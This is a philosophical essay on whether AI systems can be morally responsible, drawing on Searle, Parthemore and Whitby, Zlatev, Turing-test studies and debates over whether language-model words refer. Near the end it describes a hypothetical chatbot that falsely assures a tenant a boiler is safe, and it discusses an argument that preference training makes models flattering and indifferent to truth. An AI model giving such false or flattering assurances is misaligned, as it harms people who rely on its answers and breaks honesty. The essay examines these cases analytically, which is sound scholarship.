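The requirement that an agent be able to grasp what it is doing, and why it might be wrong, is plausible if the agent need not be thinking about these things at the time. The night guard who forgot to check the door wasn't thinking about burglars, but he can be at fault because he could have been. The part of the requirement about wrongness is less secure. If an intelligent being can be to blame for treating someone with unjustifiable cruelty, as Talbert suggested, it may not need to see that cruelty is wrong. It would still need to know that it was hurting someone, which the man in the room doesn't know.

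The step from grasping to understanding may hide a change of meaning, though it looks trivial. Suppose a program can work out that a dose will kill, treats this as a reason to withhold it, and answers differently when the facts are different. Someone might say responsibility requires no more understanding than that. Searle would say the program has only the outward signs of understanding, but his defenders would then need to explain why blame requires more. If what is missing is the experience of knowing what a word means, the argument is now about consciousness, and the claim that responsibility requires consciousness needs its own defence. Searle himself moved in this direction, and by 2010 he was describing the room as a demonstration that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

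The Chinese Room supports the claim that no program is sufficient for understanding, but only if the man's ignorance shows that there is no understanding anywhere in the room. Defenders of the systems reply reject this inference. I don't think either side has proved its case.

Even if every premise is true, Searle's argument establishes at most that nothing thinks *solely* because it runs a program. Searle thinks that a machine can think, because he regards people as machines. He thinks that an artefact could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and he allows that a quite different chemistry might also work, as it might in Martians. He even says that a digital computer can think, in the sense that human brains run any number of programs.

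Every AI system that has harmed anyone was a physical machine running a program. To show that such a machine could not be responsible, one also has to show that nothing in it besides the program could produce understanding. Searle would readily accept this for ordinary computers, and he may be right. But he never says which causal powers of the brain matter, so his argument gives us no way to tell whether an unfamiliar machine has them.

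Moral agency therefore doesn't require strong AI to be true, because an artificial brain might be a responsible agent even if no program is sufficient for a mind. And if strong AI is true, a program that produces a mind still might not produce a responsible agent, since the mind might be like a dog's. Strong AI matters mainly for a conventional computer when the only reason to think it has a mind is the program it runs.

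Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, moves between the two questions more quickly. He rejects strong AI and describes AI as its programmers' collective intentions carried out in the physical world. He argues that either a machine is a real agent that makes its own decisions and is responsible for them, or the people who design and use it are responsible. But the five-year-old with the stone also made his own decision, and that did not make him responsible in the way an adult is.

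### Stahl on data and meaning

Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, argues that an agent needs information, which he defines as data with meaning, to act morally. Computers process data but do not grasp its meaning, so he thinks they can be moral only in a very basic sense, roughly the way a working water tap is moral because it does something useful.

Stahl gives the example of a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, or she asked him to push her, or he wanted a lorry to kill her. A bird might have startled him, or he might have taken drugs. Endlessly many facts could bear on the case, and Stahl says that no algorithm can determine in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they live in the situation and share a social world with the others in it.

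Stahl's conclusion is more cautious than Searle's. He claims only that the computers of 2004 did not grasp meaning. Following Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in a language, he thinks a later computer might learn meanings as children do, by growing up among speakers. It would probably need a body, emotions and the ability to learn. He also leaves open whether people might have good reasons to hold computers responsible even if those computers are not moral agents.

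Stahl based part of his case on a prediction that computers would fail conversational tests of moral agency for the foreseeable future, because they would not understand the situations under discussion. He also admitted that a computer able to pass Turing's original test would probably pass a moral version of it. Language models can now list the skater, the lorry and the lady's request within seconds, so computers can pick out relevant facts in conversation. Stahl could reply that the models learned to do this from people who did understand, but he can no longer cite computers' failure as evidence for his case.

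### Strong AI is not human-level AI

Searle uses "strong AI" to name a thesis about what gives something a mind, though people often use the term loosely to mean AI that is as capable as a human. "Human-level AI" describes how well a system performs, so strong AI and human-level AI don't entail each other. If a simple program really understood stories about restaurants, and nothing else, at the level of a three-year-old, strong AI would be true, but human-level AI might still be a century away. Suppose instead that the man in the room has rules for every intellectual task that people can do, and follows them fast enough to be useful. The room would be a human-level AI, but if Searle is right, it would understand nothing.

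The best-known performance test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people stop asking whether machines think and instead test whether a machine could pass for human in written conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version in which an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators judged it to be the person in 73% of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which suggests they were not just guessing.

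Without the personality instructions, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of games. The model was the same in both conditions, and telling it to act like a slangy introvert presumably didn't make it understand more. Most interrogators relied on small talk, and they tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can pass for a human stranger in a short chat, but Turing had a more demanding test in mind.

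Later results are mixed. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model took the test in Finnish, and judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This met the researchers' preset criterion for a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They consider it premature to claim that a model has passed. They appear to have used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the difference may come from the model as well as the rules.

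Some performance tests use games instead of conversation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model selects. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In one such run, it used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

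ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people deal with. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". So even a near-perfect score doesn't settle whether a system is a human-level AI, though it is strong evidence that computers can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

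Such a score is much weaker evidence for strong AI. In 1948 Turing described a chess program, written on paper, that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess. With enough paper and time, someone could in principle carry out Astra's calculations without knowing that the calculations had anything to do with a game. Searle would expect Astra to do well and would still deny that it understood anything. ARC Prize itself puts "understands" in quotation marks when describing how these models master a game.

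This means no test result could refute Searle's position, which is also a reason to be uneasy about it. We judge that other people understand us largely from what they say and do. Searle accepts that it would be reasonable to judge a humanlike robot the same way until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. But a complete account of someone's neurons might explain her behaviour too, and we wouldn't conclude that she had no mind. Searle can say that neurons produce minds and programs do not, but that is what he set out to prove. Even if an inquiry into the hospital death established everything the program did, and everything it would have done if the patient had been different, Searle and Dennett would still disagree about whether the program knew it was killing the patient.

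## Parthemore and Whitby's sign-using agent

Joel Parthemore of Lund University and Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex think an agent could not be morally responsible for anything if, like the man in the Chinese Room, it could only hand out signs without knowing what they stand for. *Moral agency, moral responsibility, and artefacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2012) sets five conditions for responsibility, the last of which is that the agent can produce signs and understand other people's. A companion paper, *When is any agent a moral agent?* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2013), considers how people should and should not decide that something is a moral agent.

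Parthemore and Whitby define a moral agent as one that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. This is much stricter than Floridi and Sanders's definition, which a program meets if it can kill or cure a patient. Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to act for appropriate reasons and by appropriate means, as well as to produce the right result.

### Four levels of meaning

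The order of the five conditions comes from the linguist Jordan Zlatev's theory of meaning. *The semiotic hierarchy* (Zlatev, 2009) distinguishes four levels of meaning: life, consciousness, the sign function and language. Each level depends on the one before it.

"Meaning" here covers much more than the meaning of words. Zlatev (2018) explains in *Meaning making from life to language* that something has meaning for a subject if the subject can experience it and it has some value for the subject. A sound too high for human ears is meaningless to us. So is a single speck of dust on the floor, at least until enough dust collects that someone has to clean the room.

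Food can illustrate all four levels. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which has value for it because sugar keeps it alive. A dog experiences the smell of meat and wants to eat it. A traveller who doesn't speak the local language points to her mouth and pretends to chew, so that a shopkeeper will understand that she wants food. The shopkeeper can tell the next customer that the bread will come tomorrow unless the road floods. The traveller could not use her gesture as a sign unless she were aware of both the gesture and the food. Zlatev thinks that only a living body, for which things can go well or badly, could be aware of anything.

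Zlatev later decided that the original hierarchy was too rigid and looked like the medieval ladder of being, with plants at the bottom and God at the top. In the revised version, the higher levels also reshape the lower ones. He renamed consciousness "subjectivity" and added a fifth level, *intersubjectivity*, between it and the sign function, for experiences that subjects share. Much communication belongs on this level. When Zlatev's dog is hungry, she leads him to her bowl, and he understands her although she has not used a sign in his sense.

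Parthemore and Whitby connect meaning to responsibility by arguing that people who hold an agent to account for an action assume that it had moral meaning for her as well as for them. If meaning depends on life and consciousness, then so does responsibility.

### A body and a life

Parthemore and Whitby's first condition is that a moral agent must be *embedded* and *embodied*. To be embedded, she has to live among other moral agents and share with them a practice of giving and weighing moral reasons. To be embodied, she needs a physical form that lets her carry out the actions others hold her accountable for and give them evidence that they should hold her accountable.

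A character in a computer simulation has a body only in a weak sense, and Parthemore and Whitby, following Zlatev, warn against confusing a model of an agent with an agent. But requiring a suitable body may exclude fewer artificial agents than it appears to. A program that moves money between real bank accounts can do real harm without limbs. If a suitable body is whatever allows an agent to perform the relevant actions, then a computer connected to the bank has a suitable body.

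The next condition is that the agent is alive. Parthemore and Whitby explain this using *autopoiesis*, or self-making, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep it running and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A living cell, for example, turns nutrients into proteins and fats. Some of these form a membrane, which holds the cell's chemicals together so that they can keep reacting and making more proteins and membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and relies on others to make its machines and repair its roof.

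The definition is about how a system is organised and leaves out DNA, reproduction and evolution. It doesn't restrict what the system is made of, so something could be alive in this sense without being biological in the ordinary way. How the system came to exist doesn't matter either. Philosophers sometimes imagine Swamp Man, a being that forms by pure chance as an exact copy of a living man. Parthemore and Whitby think such a being could in principle be a moral agent, although Zlatev disagrees.

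### Concepts and a self

A moral agent also has to be a sophisticated user of concepts. Parthemore and Whitby treat having a concept as having certain abilities, and they think some animals have simple concepts. But a moral agent needs an explicit concept of morality, including some idea of what it means to her to be a moral agent. She has to be able to examine her own thoughts, not just the things she usually thinks about, and ask whether those thoughts are right.

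She must also be able to connect her moral thoughts. If she thinks it is wrong for her flatmate to read her letters, she must be able to relate that to reading her flatmate's letters. She must also be able to work out a more general wrong from several particular ones, such as reading someone's letters, opening his parcels and listening at his door.

The demand for an *explicit* concept of morality seems too strong. A burglar may never have thought about what it means to be a moral agent, but he is still to blame for the burglary. Parthemore and Whitby say an agent needs only an implicit grasp of the concept of a concept, because many people have only a vague idea of what a concept is. Many people are just as vague about morality, and if an implicit grasp of morality were also enough, the burglar could still be blamed.

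The agent must also be self-aware enough to think of herself as someone with thoughts and intentions. An animal that can tell whether it will fit through a gap has some awareness of itself, but it need not think about itself. If the agent couldn't grasp that she, rather than someone else, broke a window, she could not hold herself responsible for breaking it. Parthemore and Whitby conclude that nobody else could hold her responsible either.

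Some researchers have claimed that software already has something close to this. LIDA is a model of the mind based on the theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Uma Ramamurthy and Stan Franklin, who work on LIDA, wrote that it has a "volitional self" because it represents its deliberate actions as streams of behaviour. Parthemore and Whitby reply that it is unclear whether LIDA is suitably embodied, whether it is alive, and whether it has the right sort of concepts. They also repeat the warning about confusing a model with the thing it models. The warning is fair, but it can't settle the matter by itself, because some models do what the thing they model does, as when a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums.

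### What makes something a sign

In everyday English, almost anything that tells us something can be a sign. Parthemore and Whitby have a narrower idea, which they take partly from the semiotician Göran Sonesson. A sign has an *expression*, which someone perceives, and a *content*, to which the expression directs her attention. Zlatev gives Sonesson's definition in three parts:

- The expression and the content form a whole that is relatively independent of the thing the sign stands for.
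- The people who use the sign distinguish the expression from the content.
- They perceive the expression more directly, but they are thinking mainly about the content.

Suppose a man pins a drawing of a snarling dog to his gate. The expression is ink on paper, the content is a fierce dog, and the drawing stands for the dog in his kitchen. A visitor sees the ink and thinks about the dog, but knows that the drawing isn't a dog. If the dog died, the drawing would still mean the same thing, though it would no longer be true.

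The drawing works by likeness. Zlatev says he can also think of his dog when he sees her collar, which has a physical connection with her, or hears her name, which is hers only by convention. Parthemore and Whitby are interested in conventional signs, which people in a community use with the intention of communicating. A handshake can stand for friendship because people treat it that way. A collar left on the floor by accident isn't a conventional sign, because nobody meant anything by it.

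Having a sign is more demanding than having a concept. Parthemore and Whitby think a concept requires only an *implicit* distinction between form and content, whereas someone who uses a sign has to be aware that one thing stands for another. The man in the Chinese Room sees the Chinese characters but has no access to their content, so they aren't signs for him, although the English words in his rule book are.

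Language is the top level of Zlatev's hierarchy. It is a system of conventional signs that combine with one another, which lets a speaker say that something didn't happen, or would have happened if the road had flooded. Parthemore and Whitby require only the level below. They think an agent must be able to communicate evidence of her moral agency, but that gestures or pictures could be enough. Suppose a man who lost his speech in a stroke knocks over his neighbour's vase. He can point to the pieces and then to himself, and put his hand on his heart. He is still responsible for what he does, even though he can't speak.

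The demand for concepts may still create a need for language, because it is hard to see how anyone could acquire an explicit concept of morality from pictures and gestures alone. Even then, people would normally need language to *become* responsible agents, but might not need it to remain responsible.

### A map of lying

Parthemore and Whitby dislike pass-or-fail tests of moral agency and propose that researchers map an agent's moral concepts instead. They start from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of *conceptual spaces*, in which things are more similar the closer together they are in a space.

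The standard example is colour. Every colour has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, which together fix its position in a three-dimensional space. These dimensions are *integral*, meaning that nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the others. Each colour concept has a prototype, or most typical case, and covers all the points nearer to that prototype than to any other. A reddish orange counts as red rather than orange if it is closer to typical red than to typical orange.

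The dimensions of a moral concept are much less obvious. Parthemore's extension of the theory therefore gives all concepts the same three axes. Parthemore and Whitby illustrate them with the concept LIE.

- *Generality* runs from broad concepts to narrow ones. Lying is one kind of moral action. Cheating on your taxes is one kind of lying, and cheating on your 2012 income taxes is narrower still.
- *Abstraction* runs from concrete concepts to higher-order ones. A mask, which presents a false face, is more concrete than a lie. A lie to cover a lie is more abstract, and so is lying about lying.
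- *Alternatives* are what we get by varying the integral dimensions of a concept. For lying, these include the choice of words, how many relevant facts the speaker leaves out, and how much false information he puts in. Varying the last two produces the philosopher Sissela Bok's distinction between lies of omission and lies of commission.

A man selling a car with bad brakes lies by commission if he tells the buyer that the brakes are new, and by omission if he talks about the paintwork and never mentions the brakes. If the buyer later complains and the man claims he didn't know about the brakes, he is lying to cover a lie. Someone who understands lying can see how these lies are related. The theory comes with mind-mapping software that lets a user draw such relations and look for gaps.

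A map can show partial understanding, which a pass or a fail can't. An agent might recognise every false statement as a lie but see nothing wrong with the speech about the paintwork. But a map can't easily show whether the agent cares. The car salesman uses his understanding of lying to lie better, and his map of it is probably more detailed than his customer's.

### Three marks and a burden of proof

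A map also needs some behaviour to draw on. Parthemore and Whitby adapt three marks from work by the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels on whether animals have concepts. Before we call something a moral agent, it should at least do the following:

- derive general moral principles from particular cases, and apply general principles to particular cases;
- behave flexibly on the basis of this ability, especially in situations that are new to it;
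- show surprise or frustration when someone violates its moral expectations.

A girl whose brother keeps hiding her shoes might conclude that it's unkind to hide people's things, and so leave her grandfather's glasses where they are. She might still hide his birthday present, because she can see that this is different. If her brother promised to stop and then hid her school bag, she would be furious.

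Parthemore and Whitby believe that no agent could do all this without meeting the five conditions. This makes their view easier to test, since a system that showed the marks but wasn't alive would be a counterexample. They could reply that the system only appeared to show them. For a language model, whether that was true would depend on whether the model means the words it produces.

Parthemore and Whitby believe that all five conditions are necessary, but they don't claim that the conditions are sufficient. They say that they are describing moral agents, not defining them. So someone who says that her lifeless program is a moral agent isn't contradicting herself, but she has to explain why people should take her literally.

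These claims differ in strength. If life is necessary, no explanation of why a lifeless program is responsible could be correct. If the absence of life only shifts the burden of proof, it is a reason to be suspicious of lifeless moral agents but not to rule them out, and a good enough explanation would succeed. Someone can hold both views by believing that life is necessary while admitting that they might be wrong.

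The explanation also has to go beyond the fact that people find it natural to treat the machine as one of them. Parthemore and Whitby point out that in the 1970s people had heartfelt conversations with the chatbot ELIZA and were angry when someone interrupted. They think it is sometimes right to treat a machine *as if* it were a moral agent when it isn't. Their example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006. They claim it is wrong to kick an AIBO in a way that it isn't wrong to kick a laptop, because the AIBO looks and behaves a little like a dog and, above all, has a dog's role in its owner's life. Being kicked is something that happens to moral patients, so the example has little to do with moral agency. But it illustrates a reaction that people might be right to have even though nothing inside the machine justifies it.

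### The woman who cannot signal

In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2014) argue that responsibility requires signs because we can't hold an agent responsible unless she can communicate evidence of her responsibility. This could be a point about us, since we need evidence before we judge anyone. An agent might still be responsible without being able to show it, just as a burglar who wears gloves was still in the house. But Parthemore and Whitby seem to be making a stronger claim, because they say that "a 'private' moral world is not enough".

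Suppose a woman poisons her brother for his money. Before anyone suspects her, a stroke leaves her unable to move even her eyes. She is conscious and remembers everything, but nobody knows how to get an answer from her. She is still responsible for the poisoning.

This is not yet a counterexample, because she could use signs when she poisoned her brother, and we can reasonably read the condition as applying to the time of the action. Suppose that after the stroke, her brother's widow visits every afternoon to read to her, and the woman spends those afternoons planning how, if she ever recovers, she will poison the widow too. She can't act on the plan. But if Smith is right that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, then she is responsible for the plan, and for the contempt behind it, at a time when she can't communicate with anyone.

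Parthemore and Whitby could reply that the paralysed woman still has the ability to use signs, because she knows what a nod is and what it would mean to nod. She is like a pianist whose hands are tied, who still has the skill to play and lacks only the opportunity. That seems right, but it changes the condition. An agent now needs only the kind of mind that could use signs if it had a way to express them, even if it can't communicate. A computer with no screen or speaker might also have such a mind.

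The change makes little difference to agents that do harm in the outside world, since nearly all of them can signal in some way. If the woman could press a button to release the poison, she could also agree a code with someone and press it once for "yes" and twice for "no". A robot that can swing an arm can do the same, but it might not understand that one press *stands for* "yes". If the sign condition excludes the robot, it is because the robot lacks this understanding.

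A harder case would be a woman completely paralysed since birth who somehow thought about right and wrong without ever having exchanged a sign with anyone. Parthemore and Whitby hold that some moral thinking is social from the start, so they might well doubt that she could develop any moral concepts. That is plausible as a claim about human development, but they also say that an unusual history should not disqualify an agent. If chance could assemble Swamp Man with his moral concepts already in place, he would not have needed anyone to teach him.

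### Blame as a message

The best support for the sign condition comes from philosophers who see holding someone responsible as a way of talking to her. Gary Watson, in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), suggested that the reactive attitudes Strawson described, such as resentment, are already a kind of communication. They express a demand, and they make sense only if their target could understand it. This explains why it is a mistake to resent a branch, and why there's no point in being indignant with a baby who pulls your hair.

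Stephen Darwall developed a related idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts, hoping he'll move because he wants there to be less pain in the world. Or you could demand that he get off, because it's your foot and he has no right to stand on it. Darwall thinks moral obligation involves demands like this one, which people have the authority to make of each other. Someone who makes such a demand assumes that the other person can recognise her authority and act on it.

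In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna compared holding someone responsible to having a conversation. Suppose a man fails to turn up to his friend's wedding. His absence, like an insult, suggests that he doesn't value the friendship much. The friend responds with a cold message. The man can then explain that his train broke down, or apologise. On McKenna's view, responsible agents understand how other people may interpret what they do.

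If blame is a demand addressed to someone, then being able to understand such demands is part of what makes a person an appropriate target of blame, not merely evidence that she is one. This supports only the half of Parthemore and Whitby's condition that concerns understanding. Watson's argument requires an agent to understand the demand, but doesn't obviously require her to be able to reply. McKenna's account gives more weight to the reply. Even so, if the widow discovers the truth and tells the paralysed woman what she thinks of her, the woman can understand every word and think of an answer, though she can't deliver it.

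Talbert observes that people stay angry with the dead, which is a problem for the conversational view because the dead can't understand anything. A defender of the view might reply that such anger still takes the form of a demand, even though it can't be delivered, and that it is appropriate because the dead person could have understood the demand when he did wrong. If that reply is right, responsibility requires an ability to understand moral demands at the time of the action, and the ability to produce signs matters mostly as evidence of that ability.

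Zlatev's dog communicates without signs, which raises the question of whether understanding a demand requires them. A dog that cowers when its owner shouts has noticed that he is angry. It probably doesn't understand that he is angry about the slippers it chewed that morning, or that it ought to have left them alone. Blame is usually about a past act and a standard that the person failed to meet. Neither can be perceived at the time of blaming, so something has to stand for them. This is a good argument that accountability requires the sign function as Sonesson defines it. It is a weaker argument that the signs must be conventional, because a wife can sometimes remind her husband of last night's behaviour with a look that nobody else would understand.

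### Could an artefact be alive?

Parthemore and Whitby insist that a moral agent must be alive, but they also call an artificial moral agent "conceivable and, *prima facie*, theoretically possible". These claims are consistent because a system that made and maintained its own parts would be autopoietic even if engineers had built the first version.

Parthemore and Whitby follow Zlatev in explaining why life should matter. Moral meaning has to be meaning *for the agent*, which it can't be if some outside authority has decided what she values. A living thing has values of its own because it has to keep itself alive. Many people have a similar worry about existing AI. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within objectives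 that someone programmed in advance.

But having values of one's own is different from making one's own parts. A robot might gradually change its mind about what is worth doing, after years of arguing with its neighbours, and still go to a garage whenever it needs a new knee. It wouldn't be autopoietic, since other people make its knees. If engineers instead created a living creature and fixed all its preferences in advance, it would be autopoietic, but the worry about outside authority would apply to it in full. Self-preservation also seems a strange foundation for morality, which sometimes requires people to risk their lives.

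Suppose the surgeons who replace the woman's neurons with chips go on to replace the rest of her body with manufactured parts. These parts do not grow or repair themselves, and technicians change them when they wear out. By Maturana and Varela's definition she is no longer alive, but she still loves her children, worries about money and understands what her neighbours say when they are angry with her. If she robbed a bank, very few people would excuse her on the ground that her body no longer produced its own cells.

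Parthemore and Whitby might answer that she is now only a model of a woman, and that all her love and worry ended when she lost her last living cell. They might instead say that she is responsible because she used to be alive, but that would be hard to reconcile with their treatment of Swamp Man, where they say that history isn't what matters. The case rests on an intuition that someone convinced that only living things can value anything won't share.

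Konderak (2015), in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*, challenges the dependence of signs on life more directly, arguing that some computer programs use signs themselves. He is replying to James Fetzer, who denied this and argued, much as Searle did, that the numerals on a pocket calculator mean something only to its user. Fetzer thought something is a sign for a system only if it affects the system's behaviour because of what it stands for.

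Konderak thinks that a program called SNePS can satisfy this requirement. SNePS turns a sentence it is given into a network of linked concepts, compares this with its stored beliefs, draws conclusions, and may then answer a question or carry out an instruction. In a robot, other layers of the program connect its concepts to what the robot perceives and does. One objection is that a programmer put some of the symbols there. Konderak replies with a thought experiment in which a scientist makes an exact physical copy of you. The copy's words would at first refer to nothing, but they would come to refer to things as the copy interacted with the world. He sees no reason why a program's symbols couldn't do the same.

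This is a good reply to the claim that symbols that begin inside a machine can never come to be about anything. It's less clear that the reply answers Zlatev. The sentence about Russia changes what the program will do next, but nothing in Konderak's description suggests that the program has any stake in whether the sentence is true. Zlatev would say that the sentence has no value for the program and is therefore meaningless to it.

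If that is the real objection, however, the requirement that matters is having something at stake. Being alive is the only way we know of to meet it, so we have good reason to demand an explanation from anyone who says that a lifeless system is responsible. As in the case of the woman with the manufactured body, the explanation could describe what matters to the system and how it responds when others make demands on it, without mentioning how it gets replacement parts.

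## Language models: do they mean what they say and give their own reasons?

A landlord sets up a chatbot to answer his tenants' questions. One tenant asks whether she can use the old boiler in her flat. The chatbot replies that the boiler passed an inspection in March and is safe, although nobody has inspected it for years. She turns it on and ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. When her sister asks the chatbot why it gave that answer, it apologises and says it misread the inspection record.

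If the landlord had given these replies, we would assume he was talking about the boiler, was vouching for it, and had some idea why he had called it safe. In people these abilities normally come together, which may be why Parthemore and Whitby treated the use of signs as a single condition. A chatbot might have some of them and lack others. Skill with signs, or *semiotic proficiency*, includes at least the abilities to use expressions fluently, refer to things, make assertions that commit the speaker, and give the reasons on which one actually acted.

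A language model is a large network of numerical weights. Engineers first train it on a large amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The network represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank the model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Engineers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly.

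Nobody seriously disputes any more that the result is fluent. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 could pass for a human stranger in a five-minute chat. Fluency matters to the boiler case because the woman would have ignored a garbled reply. But the man in the Chinese Room also produces fluent Chinese, without understanding it, so we can't tell from fluency whether a system is talking about anything.

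### Do the words refer to anything?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner who looks up one string of characters finds only more characters, and looking those up leads to still more. The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols inside a machine could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad was less pessimistic than Searle. Harnad was asking how symbols get their meaning, whether or not the system understands them, and he thought the problem had a solution.

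Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define the *form* of language as its observable marks and sounds, and its *meaning* as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. If someone says "Open the window!", her intention is about a window, which is outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this relation.

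Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and, though it knows no English, uses statistics to learn to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in response to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, returned "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

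This was a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's claim of principle could still be true, because the model might be recombining the advice of people who had met bears. But that claim covers only systems trained only on form, and developers now also train most chatbots on people's rankings of answers, and often on images.

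The octopus is also a misleading stand-in for a language model when we ask about responsibility, because it wants company and deceives A to get it. We wouldn't blame it for bad advice about bears, but we might blame it for pretending to be B if it realised there was someone at the other end. A language model might lack even the intention to deceive.

*Externalists* about reference think that what a word refers to depends partly on its history outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this view to argue that a language model's words may refer to things because the text it was trained on came from people who were talking about those things. Their example is Lucy, who has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never met Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses his name, so a speaker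 can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy has intentions, which a model may lack. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker borrows a name by intending to use it for whatever the people she got it from used it for. If Kripke is right, we have to decide whether models have intentions before we can decide whether their words refer. Also, a history of use may give a model's words only derived intentionality, which Searle always accepted that computers could have.

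Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that a model's internal states can have meaning of their own. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects words to perception and movement.
- *Relational grounding* connects words to other words.
- *Communicative grounding* relies on what the participants in a conversation share.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to a store of knowledge.
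- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only to other representations. Even a model trained on complete recordings of everything millions of people had seen, heard and done would still be predicting recordings.

They think referential grounding requires two relations. First, the internal state has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system has to use that information. Second, the system needs a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function, so that the state can be wrong. A neuron that evolved to detect edges is in error when it fires with no edge present, whereas smoke without fire isn't a mistake.

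A language model gets its information second-hand, as do most people who talk about enriched uranium, and their words still refer to uranium. Training on next-token prediction alone gives the model only the function of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing statements that match the world when people reward truthful answers. The reply about the boiler would then fail by the model's own standard as well as the tenant's. This training history is close to the kind Dretske demanded, and it requires neither a camera nor a body.

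The weak point is the inference that rewarding true answers gives a model the function of producing them. The people who rank answers can reward only what looks true to them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this training makes models polite to their users and indifferent to the truth. If so, the function of the boiler answer may have been to satisfy the tenant, and it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a model needn't be accurate to have the right function, since a prey animal's alarm response can have the function of detecting predators even though it often gives false alarms. That shows a model could have this function despite many errors, but not that training gave it this function. The argument is probably stronger when the reward depends on a fact that nobody has to judge, such as whether code runs.

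Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly decline to say that the argument is evidence that the model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from the argument, if it works, without such evidence. For responsibility, we gain fairly little. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a single group of neurons can represent an edge, and nobody holds neurons responsible for anything. The chatbot's word "boiler" could be about boilers even if nothing in the system understood that a faulty one can kill.

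### Semioticians on machines

Scholars of signs tend to treat this as a question about interpretation. Walsh Matthews and Danesi (2019), in *AI*, hold that a computer processes input to produce a required output, whereas a human mind interprets information in light of its body and life. They borrow from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll the idea that each species filters the world according to its anatomy. A program also filters the world, but its designers made the filter, and the program has nothing that corresponds to the emotional parts of a brain. They therefore doubt that a machine recognises a face in the sense that a person does.

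This describes a difference without showing that interpretation depends on it. Konderak, who argued that the program SNePS uses signs, says more about what interpreting involves. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a sign has three parts: the sign itself, its object, and an *interpretant*, which captures the respect in which the sign stands for the object. Konderak's example is a Woody Allen joke about a man who speed-reads *War and Peace* and reports that it involves Russia. The book is the sign, the events in Russia are the object, and the man has picked out one thin aspect of them. For Konderak, a machine interprets signs if it can select an aspect based on its own knowledge and aims, rather than having its programmer select it, and can revise the selection as it learns.

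A language model does much of this. When asked about *War and Peace*, it will pick out the supply lines for a general and the marriages for a matchmaker. Nobody programmed these choices, but the user's aims guide them, and it isn't clear that the model has any other aims.

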